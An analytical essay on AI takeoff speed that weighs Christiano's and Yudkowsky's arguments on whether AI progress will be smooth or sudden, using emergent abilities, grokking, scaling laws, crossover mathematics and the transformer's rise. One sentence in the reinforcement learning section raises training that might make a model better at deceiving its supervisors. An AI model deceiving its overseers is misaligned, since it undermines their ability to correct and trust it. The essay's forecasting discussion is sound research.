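Gwern's point about GPT-3 was that a smooth trend in general performance can hide surprising new abilities. Yudkowsky remarks in the exchange with Christiano that a whole bunch of things seemed to click at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 trained with fewer than about 2 × 10²² operations scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, while versions trained with more did much better. Each point on the paper's graphs is usually a separate, finished model, so the graphs are not strictly training curves, but they raise the same question about breaks.

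Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the suddenness often came from the scoring. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they looked at in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer is exactly right, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. When they rescored the GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong symbols, performance improved steadily with model size. Testing the small models on many more questions also showed that they were already doing a little better than chance.

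A model's ability to complete a long task can seem to appear suddenly even when its error rate has been falling steadily. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues explain the jump, but it still matters to a company that needs the whole task finished, because a model that gets 95 of the 100 steps right is nearly useless to it. Their result is valuable because it shows that someone measuring the error rate could have predicted the jump. The scoring may not explain every case, though. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that on some tests models perform no better than chance until their prediction error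 falls below a certain value, even when the scoring is continuous.

*takes on takeoff*, a forum post, describes two ways an ability might appear suddenly without anyone inventing a new technique. More of the same kind of thinking might cross a threshold, as in the 100-step task. Or the network might start working differently once it is large enough.

Something like the latter does happen in very small networks. Power and colleagues reported in *Grokking* (2022) that a network learning a simple kind of arithmetic memorized its training examples within about a thousand steps but kept failing nearly every new example. Close to a million steps in, it got nearly all new examples right. This is a real break in the training curve, at least for the score on new examples. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) analyzed the internals of such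 a network and found that the general method had been forming gradually, well before the score rose.

Both sides could cite this result as support. The underlying process was gradual, as Christiano would expect. But Nanda and colleagues found the measure that showed this after working out how the finished network did its task, and someone watching the test score during training would have had no warning of the jump.

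Recent results are mixed on how well people can predict abilities in advance. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed published data and found that performance on particular tasks followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could make a predictable trend unpredictable.

Reinforcement learning seems more predictable, at least on the narrow measure that researchers have tested. After pretraining, developers now have a model write out whole solutions and reward it when the answer is correct. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) reports on more than 400,000 processor hours of such training. The researchers fitted S-shaped curves to the early part of their runs and correctly predicted the result of a run of 100,000 processor hours. Some methods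 that looked best in small runs levelled off at lower performance and did worse than others in large runs.

An S-shaped curve rises steeply without a sudden jump and then flattens, so these runs don't support the idea of a run that keeps improving. But the researchers tested the models on the same kind of problems they trained them on. We can't use a good forecast of mathematics scores to predict whether the same training will make a model better at deceiving its supervisors, or at anything else that nobody is scoring.

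### Someone can train a slightly worse system first

Even if a single training run produces all the improvement that FOOM requires, the resulting system might not surprise the world, because it might not be the first of its kind. Christiano argues that before anyone can train a really powerful AI, someone else can train a slightly worse one. This is his answer to the worry that an AI could have no effect on the world during training and then arrive fully trained.

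He argues that if a company can raise some sum today to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months ago it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train one that could merely transform it. They would have made six months of absurd profits. He applies the same reasoning to military power. If the finished system would give its owner a decisive advantage, a rival could have spent less to gain a fairly large advantage earlier, and used it to take the owner's property.

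Yudkowsky replies that "before you can evolve a human, you can evolve a Homo erectus", which is also a slightly worse human. Yet the small difference in design led to an enormous difference in what the species achieved. *Homo erectus* lived for well over a million years and never got beyond stone tools and perhaps fire.

The logarithmic rule helps clarify their disagreement. In the earlier example, a model trained with half the computation finishes at 67 instead of 70. Christiano's argument requires the drop to be this small, and for language models it roughly is. His argument also requires a system at 67 to be nearly as useful as one at 70, which can't be inferred from the rule. The score might track usefulness over the whole range, or the last three points might include whatever separates humans from *Homo erectus*.

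Christiano responds to the evolutionary case by arguing that evolution did not select apes for usefulness, so there was no reason for intermediate species to be useful. AI developers are trying to make useful systems and will take whatever usefulness they can get at each stage. Yudkowsky agrees that this difference matters but does not accept that it makes progress smooth. He argues that if a modest change to an ape's brain produced such wide abilities, then designs exist in which a small change has a huge effect, and developers might come across one.

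That exchange seems to me roughly even on AI in general, but Yudkowsky's other objections to the argument about money are stronger.

 They concern what has to happen in the outside world before the slightly worse system makes any money.

Somebody has to pay to scale up the slightly worse AI, and Yudkowsky thinks such a system often exists but doesn't produce the exciting result that would persuade a board to spend $100 million on it. If the board instead gives the next prototype a hundred times more computation, that prototype gains 20 points at once under the example's rule, and nobody has trained the systems in between. The owners also have to control the worse system well enough to use it at full strength, and Yudkowsky says Christiano simply assumes that they can. A rival also has to be close behind, which may not be true if one laboratory has the kind of lead Yudkowsky thought DeepMind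 had in 2021. He accepts that a company might make a lot of money selling a superhuman translator for six months, but he doesn't think this would change the final outcome.

Christiano's reply on funding is that early AI was cheap, and sudden progress is easier in areas where few people have spent money. AlphaZero did not have to compete with an industry that had already invested trillions. He expected that by the time AI mattered this much, companies would be spending so heavily that only a shortage of skilled people would hold them back, so one board could no longer approve a hundredfold increase. This is a good argument against a jump that comes from money alone, but a weaker one against a jump that comes from a new method, which may start out as cheap and neglected as computer Go once was.

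### When a steep run would surprise the world

Suppose a laboratory does one ten-week training run a year. Each run starts at a score of 0, and successive runs end at 60, 65 and 70. The score rises by six or seven points a week during training, while the frontier rises by five points a year. If the laboratory bought enough chips to finish each run in a day, the training curves would be seventy times steeper, but the frontier would still rise by five points a year.

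The next run should reach about 75, but it could surprise the world by reaching 95, like the new paradigm in that example. The engineers would have some warning, since they can stop and test the model at any time, and a copy saved at 85 is a slightly worse version of the final system. But that copy might be only a week older, and Christiano's argument depends on the worse version being in use for months or years, not just saved on the laboratory's disks. Byrnes expects something close to this from a future paradigm, with a single run crossing every important threshold.

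The run could also stop at 75, exactly as predicted, and still be a shock if 75 is enough for something that 70 was not. Christiano thinks this depends on whether people build the first version of a technology before or after it would be a really big deal, and that they usually build it somewhat before and then improve it. His example in 2021 was Codex, OpenAI's programming model, which he considered a far better demonstration than anything earlier but still not useful. Yudkowsky thought Codex had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level, because the next-best coding assistant was no use at all. Both descriptions fit a first version that arrives just below the level at which it would matter.

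Finally, the score may not measure the ability that proves decisive. Yudkowsky's position is compatible with steady progress on existing tasks. In his account of human evolution, natural selection improved brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, and the same brains later proved able to build nuclear plants. A record of handaxe quality might have shown steady improvement throughout. If AI develops like that, a smooth series of scores such as 60, 65, 70 and 75 could still precede a hard takeoff, and the only way to foresee it would be to test for abilities that no system yet has.

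## New systems that improve faster than the old ones

Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for several years, thinks people who apply the word "discontinuity" to his view of AGI usually misunderstand it. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, posted soon after Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*, quotes him on what he does expect.

He expects different people to build AI in different ways, each with its own learning curve. Some of these curves will be very steep early on, as Google's search engine's was between the day it didn't work and the day it worked a little. He also expects that a new system will sometimes surpass everything humans know in an afternoon, shortly after it comes online. His example is AlphaZero. Nobody says its learning curve had large breaks, but it wasn't just a slightly more trained version of the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. The engineers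 rebuilt the design, and the new system learned on a steeper curve.

So for Soares the key question is where most of the improvement in early AGI comes from. It could come from existing systems moving up their curves, or from new systems on steeper ones. (He hasn't dropped the other idea. He also expects AI that rewrites itself to improve in leaps, but he doesn't think people mainly disagree about that.)

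Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that by "discontinuity" she usually means one system doing much better than the previous one. She doesn't see why a break in a system's training would be important if it doesn't make the new system much better than the old one.

Her reply tests Soares's example well, because "steeper" can describe either the training curve or the frontier curve. AlphaGo Zero's training curve was extremely steep, but it raised the frontier only a little. The frontier speeds up only if the new kind of system keeps improving quickly after it catches up with the old ones. The afternoon in Soares's example is about training, while most of the later argument is about the frontier.

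### When people find the faster way second

Readers of another conversation between Yudkowsky and Christiano, published in February 2022, gave the clearest version of the argument. It started from an exchange in which Yudkowsky remarked that a thousand years ago humans were still not the fastest creatures on Earth, and Christiano pointed out that nobody was investing in better cheetahs.

Gwern objected that people had invested enormous sums in something very similar for thousands of years, by breeding horses. The fastest quarter horses now reach about 55 miles an hour, not far short of a cheetah. But people overtook both animals by a different route, with cars and planes. Anyone who had forecast transport or warfare from the steady improvement of horses would have been badly wrong. (Christiano said his remark had been about how natural selection differs from a human investor, and that the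 horses were mostly a distraction.)

Another reader thought the example of horses was hardly needed to make the point. There are several methods for doing most things, and some improve faster than others. If people find one that improves slowly first and one that improves quickly later, they will eventually switch, and the rate of progress will then change even if each method improves smoothly. The reader thought that by allowing for such a switch in AI, Christiano was "conceding the whole argument".

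Christiano agreed that new methods often improve faster than old ones and overtake them. He called the point obvious and said he had made it several times himself. In 2021 he had told Yudkowsky that a newcomer with a faster rate of progress could win by a giant margin. He said then that the important question was whether people first build the new thing when it is a big leap forward or when it is slightly worse than its predecessor, and he thought the second was more likely.

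As it stands, the argument supports a change in slope but not a jump in level. The printing press seems to have caused a change in slope. AI Impacts (2015) estimates that the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43 soon after the press arrived. Over a century, production would nearly double at the old rate and grow fivefold at the new one.

A sudden jump and the start of faster growth can be hard to tell apart in old records. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* counts the Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres, as a jump in the height of the tallest structure, but treats the jump as just the start of a period of faster growth. That period ended with the tallest pyramid, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

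One commenter on the 2022 conversation expected "qualitatively new ideas" to change the slope of progress. Getting such an idea to work takes a lot of detailed effort, so the first version is probably only slightly better than the best existing technology, but improvement then speeds up. On this view, a graph of progress looks smooth almost everywhere, but nobody can safely extrapolate it past the next new idea.

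The same commenter thought the distance from idea to product was shorter in software, where processors and operating systems handle many of the details. It might be shorter still for a dangerous AI, which may not need a user interface or to work with a company's other programs. But making it run fast enough could take a lot of work. If the first AGI were brilliant but extremely slow, the takeoff could still be soft.

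### Worse at first

Christiano disagrees with this commenter. He thinks new technologies usually start out worse than what already exists and take work to catch up. In a small field, nobody pays attention until the new technology is ahead. In a big field, people usually start investing well before that, and they invest a significant fraction of what they spend on the established technology. He thinks this was true of solar power, fusion, digital computers, deep learning, self-driving cars and early automobiles. A forecaster in a big field can therefore follow two continuous curves, and usually has plenty of data before they cross.

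He saw AI itself this way. During the exchange he described deep learning as useless for almost all tasks, but he expected it to overtake people and other software fairly soon across a huge range of important ones. He expected the same pattern if something else replaced deep learning. He thought it reasonably likely that AI would look fairly different within twenty years, and somewhat unlikely within five.

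He allows for exceptions. If a technology has a fixed cost equal to a significant share of the whole economy, and nobody can build a smaller version, it may be much better than its predecessor as soon as anyone can build it. A company that privately puts in twenty person-years before announcing anything can also seem to outsiders to have made a jump, even though its own staff saw steady progress. But he thinks the largest thing that can appear suddenly in this way keeps shrinking relative to the field.

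He also thinks jumps are too rare to expect by default. If faster methods usually led to discontinuities, he says, history should contain many more of them. As a rough guess, about 10% of the proportional progress on problems people care about comes from big jumps and 90% from relatively smooth improvement.

Christiano cited the automobile in support of his view because there were lots of bad cars well before there were usable ones, though he admitted he didn't know much about the case. The history mostly supports him. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first self-propelled vehicle in 1769, a steam wagon that moved at about walking pace. Karl Benz's car of 1886 reached around ten miles an hour. By 1899 an electric car had exceeded sixty, faster than any horse, yet the number of horses in the United States kept rising until the 1910s. Self-propelled vehicles therefore took more than a century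 to become faster than horses, and even longer to overtake them in use.

The reader who had taken up Gwern's example drew the opposite lesson from the bad early cars. In the reader's view, cars got little attention and did nothing to displace horses for a long time, then suddenly became good enough to replace them. That moment matters far more to somebody with money in horses than the existence of a steam wagon. The reader seems right about the investor. Christiano also seems right about the curves, because evidence was available years before the crossover, though acting on it required believing in cars while they were still worse than horses.

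### Calculating the crossover

How much warning people get depends on a few numbers. Let the old technology's performance be A·e^(at) and the new one's B·e^(bt), where t is time in years. A and B are the starting levels and a and b are the growth rates. The new technology starts lower (B < A) and grows faster (b > a). They are equal when

A·e^(at) = B·e^(bt).

Dividing both sides by B·e^(at) and taking logarithms gives ln(A/B) = (b − a)t, so the crossover comes at

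t = ln(A/B)/(b − a).

In other words, we divide the size of the gap, in proportional terms, by the speed at which it closes.

For example, the old technology doubles every year and the new one doubles every three months, starting at 1/64 of the old level. The new one doubles four times a year and the old one once, so the gap halves three times a year. It has to halve six times for the new one to catch up, which takes two years. If the old technology starts at 100, both reach 400 at the crossover. A year later the new one is at 6,400 and the old one is at 800, so the frontier is three years ahead of its previous trend, even though it never jumped.

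But most people don't start watching when the new technology is only 1/64 as good as the old one. If they notice it when it is half as good, the gap has to halve just once more, so the new technology catches up in four months. If it is already twice as good when it first appears, there is no crossover to observe. The frontier immediately doubles, which equals one year of progress at the old rate.

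The warning also shrinks if the new curve is steeper. This table gives the time left before the crossover when the old technology doubles every year:

| New technology's level when people notice it | It doubles every three months | It doubles every month | It doubles every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 of the old | 24 months | 6.5 months | 6 weeks |
| 1/16 of the old | 16 months | 4.4 months | 4 weeks |
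| 1/4 of the old | 8 months | 2.2 months | 2 weeks |
| 1/2 of the old | 4 months | 1.1 months | 1 week |

A system that starts at 1/64 of the old system's level and doubles every hour catches up in about six hours, which is roughly the afternoon Soares describes. In Christiano's examples, new technologies took years or decades to catch up. So the two can agree about the mathematics, and that the new system starts out worse, and still expect very different amounts of warning.

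The shape of the change depends on whether the new technology replaces the old one or works alongside it. If everyone switches on the day of the crossover, the frontier has a sharp kink, from doubling yearly to doubling quarterly. Christiano usually has the second case in mind, in which we add AI's output to people's. With the same numbers, growth in the total then speeds up gradually over about two years, as AI's share of it rises. A year before the crossover, the total is growing fast enough to double in nine months, and a year after it, in a little over three months.

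The formula assumes that both growth rates stay constant, but many technologies improve quickly while they are bad and then stall before they catch up. Fusion, which is on Christiano's list, has not yet overtaken any older technology. Someone who notices a newcomer at 1/64 of the old level has two years of warning according to the formula, but if only one in twenty fast-growing newcomers eventually wins, this one probably won't. The forecast is much more reliable once the newcomer reaches half the old level, but that leaves much less time to use it. One supporter of Christiano's view was more optimistic and thought that an outside observer could extrapolate both trends and predict, at least three years ahead, which technology would reach transformative AI.

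Whether takeoff is hard depends on how good the new kind of system is when it first works and how soon people recognize what it is, so the argument for steeper curves doesn't settle the question. For several reasons, including the amount of computing power that would already be available, a new kind of AI might be strong when it first appears.

### Money that arrives late

Christiano finds the weak early versions reassuring, but the reader who defended the horse example thought they made a hard takeoff more likely. People put fewer resources into a technology while it is worse than the alternative, so it has more room for rapid improvement when they switch.

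We can add this to the calculation. Say that serious investment would make the new technology eight times better, once, whenever it comes. If investors arrive when it is at 1/64 of the old level, they lift it to 1/8. The frontier doesn't move, and the crossover is still a year away. If they wait until it is at half the old level, the same investment lifts it to four times the old level, and the frontier jumps by two years of progress. (In practice it takes time to hire people and buy machines, so the rise would be spread over months or years.)

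Early investment therefore uses up the easy gains while the technology is still behind, whereas late investment leaves them until they matter. The reader's point about neglect is correct as far as it goes. It doesn't refute Christiano's claim that big fields attract investment early, but it does show how much depends on that claim.

The same reader agreed with Christiano that few new technologies, far fewer than 30%, appear suddenly and overtake the competition. But the distribution of impact is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few technologies have most of the effect, so a small number of surprises could matter more than all the predictable improvements together. The reader added that an investor in horses in the late 1800s could have made Christiano's argument almost word for word and still lost everything when cars replaced horses.

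Christiano partly answers this. His estimate that jumps account for about a tenth of progress takes the size of each advance into account, so it already gives a big jump more weight than a small one. Elsewhere he says jumps are responsible for a very small share of technological progress however we measure it. But if the distribution has a heavy tail, the record of any particular period may not include the largest kind of event. For example, a study of every explosive up to 1940 would have had a large sample with no atomic bombs in it. Christiano is also measuring the share of progress that comes from jumps, while the reader was talking about the share of consequences.

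The reader concluded that only positive knowledge about a new technology can protect people from surprise. Without it, the reader argued, people have to guess from how often such surprises have happened, as the horse investor did, and curves of world output can't reflect a phenomenon that nobody has discovered. This conclusion seems too strong, because the frequency of past jumps is a reasonable starting point when we know nothing else, and the reader's own probability of a hard takeoff also needs a basis. But it is a fair warning against treating a low frequency as knowledge of how the next kind of AI will work.

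### New ideas that leave the slope alone

Many new ideas continue an existing trend without changing its slope. One reader recalled the chip designer Jim Keller describing Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip, as a series of S-curves. Each technique for shrinking transistors works over a limited range of sizes, and then engineers have to find another. The trend stays a straight line on a logarithmic graph. The reader suspected that this is surprisingly common, and that ideas that look revolutionary often just keep an existing exponential going.

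This is a serious problem for anyone who expects progress to speed up because new ideas keep arriving. A field can replace its methods every few years and never speed up. This is less reassuring about any single idea, because each one makes a large difference to what would have happened without it. If a technique runs out after an eightfold improvement, progress stops unless a successor replaces it. The successor then deserves credit for everything that follows, even though the graph shows no acceleration.

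Algorithms can show a change of slope more clearly, because mathematicians can work out how the computation a method needs grows with the size of the problem. Another reader asked Christiano about cases in which a new algorithm greatly reduces the computation a task needs by changing the exponent. For example, an old method might need n² steps for a problem of size n, and a new one 1,000 × n. The old method needs fewer steps for problems smaller than 1,000, but at a size of one million the new method needs a thousand times fewer.

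Whether users experience a jump depends on when somebody finds the new method. If it exists before anyone has problems with more than 1,000 parts, people will switch as their problems grow past that size and see only a change of slope. If nobody finds it until typical problems have a million parts, the computation needed to solve them falls a thousandfold on the day it comes out.

Christiano thought the second case was rare, even for problems with small research communities and little money. He said people usually find a fairly good algorithm quickly and then make slow progress. The exceptions he could think of were mostly technicalities, such as a new method that is much faster in the worst case but not in practice. The reader largely accepted this, and said that performance improves gradually even when ideas arrive suddenly, because turning an idea into performance takes work, money and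 further ideas.

### From LSTMs to transformers

Language models are an example of one kind of system overtaking another. Before 2017, the usual choice was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that processes a text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, can directly use every earlier word within its range. The first transformer started slightly ahead, beating the best English-to-German translation systems by about two points on a hundred-point scale.

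Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers at many sizes and found that the transformers' advantage in predicting text grew with model size. LSTMs did about as well as transformers on words near the beginning of a passage, but their predictions stopped improving after roughly the first hundred words, while the transformers' predictions kept improving as the preceding text got longer.

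That is a steeper curve in almost exactly Soares's sense, though the horizontal axis is model size, not date. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern in how much computation each design needs. Many of the innovations it tested save about the same proportion of computation at any scale, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the amount of computation used. The paper attributes most of the gains in training efficiency it could account for between 2012 and 2023 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

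In 2021, Yudkowsky asked what adding transformers would do to graphs of progress, and Christiano said he didn't think the graphs jumped much. He said the transformer helped significantly on the tasks of the time, but the improvement wasn't huge compared with the gain from continuing to make models larger. He added that transformers had arrived before people started testing models on the tasks where transformers help a lot. This matches the algorithm example. Researchers found the better method while models were still small, and its advantage grew as they scaled it up.

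Yudkowsky said the same pattern would fit his own forecast quite well. He said the technology that ends the world might generalize to a task that few people were working on and improve much faster there, without giving a big jump on existing tasks. The graphs that people were already watching would then give almost no warning.

Architectures since the transformer have differed much less from one another. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) compared their new design with two versions of the transformer and other recent architectures. A commenter on takeoff read the results as showing that the computation needed to reach a given level of prediction varies only about sixfold among them. The curves of prediction against computation rarely cross, so a better architecture has roughly the same effect as multiplying a laboratory's computing power by a fixed amount. If laboratories triple their computing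 power every year, a sixfold advantage equals a little over a year and a half of growth.

The commenter thought this similarity was probably mostly a selection effect, since researchers tend to publish designs that can compete with the transformer. The tests were also small by the standards of frontier models, and the multiples could change at larger scales. Another commenter saw no sign that today's architectures are close to the best possible, and thought something could still beat the transformer as decisively as the transformer beats simpler networks. The evidence so far is one clear change of slope followed by several years of modest multiples, which gives little indication of when the next change of slope will come.

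Developers could also scale up a new architecture faster today than they could the transformer. In 2017 nobody could immediately train a transformer a million times larger than the first one. If somebody now finds a method whose advantage grows with scale, the data centers to use it already exist.

### What counts as a crowded field

Christiano expects people to invest early because many will work on anything obviously very valuable, using every approach they can see. He also thinks sudden jumps are easier where people have spent little, so progress towards anything that valuable should usually be gradual.

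The commenter who wrote about "qualitatively new ideas" objected that this depends on what we call a field. The Wright brothers had few rivals if we count only people building airplanes, but more if we include people working on balloons and airships. When a startup beats large companies, we can say that its particular problem was uncrowded even though software was crowded. If a small group built transformative AI using some "Technology X", a defender of Christiano could likewise say that Technology X was an uncrowded field within the crowded field of AI, so the theory predicts the jump.

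One reply was that, under the theory, progress should be jumpier the more narrowly we define the field, and the jumps should average out in a broad field. The commenter agreed but asked how to do the averaging. By some measures, the Manhattan Project was a small jump in military technology as a whole, yet its own subfield had an outsized effect on the world.

A field's average rate of progress can hide a very large jump in one subfield. Suppose a field has a hundred subfields that each improve by 10% a year, and then one of them improves a hundredfold in a single year. With equal weights, the geometric average of their improvements rises only from 10% to about 15% that year.

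Another commenter suggested looking at all startups and not only at the winners. If startups as a group returned 100% a year and the rest of the economy 5%, something would be wrong with Christiano's model. But if they return 10% once we include the many failures, that looks like an ordinary reward for taking risks. The original commenter replied that this is about what people should expect on average, and that a smooth expectation is compatible with a very jumpy outcome. (The expected value of a lottery ticket changes very little before the draw.)

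The kind of progress available in a field may also determine how many people work in it. Many people join a field with many small, profitable improvements, because they can contribute without being extraordinary and get paid for it. There is room for only a few contributors when the remaining improvements are few and large. If so, the large number of people working on AI today shows that many small, profitable improvements are available now, but it is weaker evidence that no large improvement will come later.

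The commenter also questioned whether economics could settle the matter. In a universe where the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a black hole that destroys the Earth, economic history might look just like ours. It would be strange for people there to argue that the collider can't destroy the world because it costs too small a fraction of world output, and they would do better to study the physics.

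Christiano answered that he was predicting relatively smooth improvement in what AI can do, not that AI would be safe or that its risks would build up slowly. A supporter added that the analogy fails because a black hole has no commercial use. A system that is dangerous because it is very intelligent could also earn billions of dollars, and so could a slightly worse one. This is a good reply if intelligence is the source of the danger and people can and do use the weaker version.

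The boundary problem is easier if we define a field by its task rather than its method. Christiano does this when he says he would be surprised if an uncrowded technology rapidly overtook the best existing one at something people care a lot about, even something as broad as making money. If that happened, nobody could defend his prediction by pointing out that few people had been working on the new technology. He also says that big applications of AI based on clever insights in uncrowded areas would seriously challenge his view, provided everyone agreed on what counted as "big" and "uncrowded".

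### Secrets

Yudkowsky makes a similar objection with an idea from the investor Peter Thiel. A *Thielian secret* is an important fact that people could discover but few have, and knowing it gives them an advantage. Yudkowsky reads *Takeoff speeds* as describing a world with no such secrets about AGI. In that world, everybody important knows which path leads to AGI and how profitable it is, so nobody can spend a billion dollars on the key path before anybody else has spent a hundred million.

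He doesn't think the real world works like that. In a world without secrets, he says, investors would have had vaccine factories ready when Covid arrived, because anyone could have calculated that the factories would be worth a great deal in a pandemic. He thinks technical advances very often happen where investment isn't dense enough for several groups to try the same thing. The Wright brothers' budget was tiny compared with total spending on travel, and the first nuclear pile was a small part of military research. When AlphaGo appeared, other companies were investing billions in better software, but no other team of about fifteen people with access to a large company's chips was trying to build a similar system.

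Christiano explains the Wright brothers differently. Their plane had to become much better before it was important, and he thinks this is closely connected to why so few people were working on it. As planes improved, they became an industry. He relies on two regularities, that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work and that larger rewards lead more people to look for them. Secrets can stay undiscovered where there is little to gain, but the way to AGI would be one of the most valuable secrets, so he expects people to look for it very hard.

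Carl Shulman, a researcher who took part in the same conversations, argued that progress in computer science has come from thousands or millions of contributors and has not depended on a few very large ideas. He accepted that growth could become extremely fast once AI improves AI. But he thought it much less likely that one secret algorithm would produce a massive leap just as that feedback gets going, which he called a "separate, additional miracle".

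Yudkowsky agrees that things often take a lot of work, but he doubts that money can always speed up that work, since a project's core group of researchers often doesn't grow usefully beyond about fifty people. Even an industry with enormous investment can have a clear leader, as chip-making does with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. He can imagine popular, heavily funded research leading straight to AGI, but in the history he knows, somebody usually had to turn a little away from the popular direction.

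Heavy investment probably uncovers secrets in the areas that receive the money. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, most of it on large language models and the machines that run them. It would be surprising if they had all missed a cheap and simple way to make those models ten times better. But their spending is weaker evidence against undiscovered improvements in methods that none of them is trying, which would include a new paradigm.

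The two men found one case to test this on. In November 2021 Yudkowsky came across EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play. At first he thought the result would falsify Christiano's view of modern AI if it held up, because DeepMind had put substantial effort into an earlier program in the same family and outsiders seemed to have leapt past it. Gwern then estimated that the earlier program would have needed about four times as much play to do equally well. Christiano replied that performance on this test had already been improving by a factor of two to four each year. DeepMind published its own similar results soon afterwards, and seemed not to have cared much about the test. Yudkowsky conceded the point, but added that if progress is occasionally jerky, Christiano should expect to win in most weeks and lose a larger amount every year or two.

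Christiano agreed that his view depends on transformative AI coming from mainstream research, by which he meant research that gets more investment than language models did in 2021. He thought research on learning Atari games quickly was at least a thousand times more neglected than anything close to transformative AI would be.

Yudkowsky imagined an advance that this kind of scrutiny would miss. In his story, one of Google's laboratories publishes a method, and people following the published test see only a 20% gain on the old curve. Another project then adapts the method to make its own AI learn continuously as it explores the world, which had not worked at all before. The crossover formula has no starting level for that ability, since B was zero until the method arrived.

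## Why a new kind of AI might arrive already strong

A new technology that starts out worse than the old one usually gives some warning, because it has to catch up first. But a new kind of AI might do nothing impressive while it lacked a few parts, and then do almost everything once it had them. Yudkowsky and Byrnes both expect something like this, and both base their arguments on the human brain. Yudkowsky compares it with a chimpanzee's and concludes that a small change in design can bring an enormous gain in ability. Byrnes thinks the brain learns by a fairly simple method that nobody has discovered yet and that language models lack.

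### From chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky's argument in Yudkowsky and Christiano has four steps:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains differ little in design. Their ancestors separated only a few million years ago, and natural selection can't add many genes in that time.
2. The difference in effect is enormous. Yudkowsky credits chimpanzees with at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human effect on the world.
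3. Humans did not evolve their abilities one field at a time. The brains that evolved for tasks like chipping handaxes could also do nuclear physics and metallurgy.
4. So there is at least one design in which a small change adds many fields at once, and AI developers may come across something similar.

A compact mechanism of this kind is a *core of generality*. Yudkowsky guesses that the human version combines some ability to reflect with abilities that chimpanzees also have, namely perception, imagination, a library of concepts, and memory for events and skills. Somebody who built this in software could make it a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many processors, and it could run some thoughts ten thousand times as fast. Evolution could do neither, so the software might go from human level to far beyond it much faster than apes became human.

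He does not say AI has to develop this way. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors, can learn shallow patterns from far more data than any animal sees. In 2021 he thought GPT-3 could handle a wide range of text problems while being less deeply general than a chimpanzee. AI like that might come first and stay around for years. But he sees no reason why the deeper mechanism should arrive only after shallow AI has spread through the economy.

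The small number of genes may not imply a new mechanism, because those genes may simply have enlarged the brain. In another conversation that month, Christiano guessed that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in brain size and number of neurons. (A human brain is about three times as large.) If so, the human case is an example of scaling, which AI companies already do. Christiano also did not think that GPT-3 lacked a core of generality, and he expected its successors to reach human level gradually.

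Yudkowsky asked why elephants aren't as intelligent as people when their brains weigh three or four times as much. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher, answered that elephants have fewer synapses, the connections between neurons. Yudkowsky also pointed out that the prefrontal cortex had grown twice as fast as the rest of the brain, which suggests that more than overall size changed. But he accepted that intelligence would be less frightening if evolution had only added more of the same brain tissue and intelligence had increased predictably as a result.

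Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had an exchange with Yudkowsky in 2021, used the first step of the argument against its conclusion. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he thinks it unlikely that the basic way humans think changed much after the split from chimpanzees, because the two species' brains are so similar and there was so little time. This counts against the view that humans gained a new kind of algorithm. It counts less against the view that a modest improvement took an existing algorithm past a threshold, but then AI could also approach the threshold gradually, with people watching.

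### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano's reply is that evolution did not select apes for usefulness. In a passage that Ngo (2020) quotes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he argues that a chimpanzee's daily life has little to do with technology, science or culture, so it would be unsurprising if simple changes made chimpanzees much better at them. Evolution does not select for skills because they will matter to distant descendants. It also acts mostly on individuals, who gain little by teaching the next generation even when the group gains a lot. When circumstances change, selection can quickly begin to favor a skill it did not favor before. AI developers want useful systems all along, so Christiano expects no such switch from them.

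He also argued that the human case is only limited evidence that intelligence naturally improves in jumps. Suppose that, even if intelligence normally improves smoothly, there was a one in three chance that evolution would produce a jump because it started rewarding different skills. If intelligence naturally improves in jumps, the chance of seeing one was at most 100%. Seeing the jump can therefore at most triple the odds that intelligence naturally improves this way, so someone who thought this 20% likely beforehand should now think it no more than about 43% likely.

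Yudkowsky answered that theories which explain away the few contrary cases should usually start with a low probability. If that probability is one in ten instead of one in three, the 20% could rise to about 71%. The limit is valid, but nobody knows how to estimate the probability it depends on.

Christiano expects developers to accept slower, more expensive systems to get generality as early as possible, so the first general AI should be weaker than a human. Yudkowsky finds this "very plausibly true" and even expects AGI before anyone tries to build something as complicated as a chimpanzee's brain. But he doesn't think this means the system would stay weak for years after its owners gave it a hundred times more computation. It might also have skills from ordinary AI training that no early human had, such as writing code or doing exact arithmetic.

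Ngo divides Christiano's reply into two questions: whether simple changes could have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. He puts the chance of a yes at 50% for the first and 30% for the second. A commenter on his essay objects that the answer to the first is obviously yes, since humans evolved somehow.

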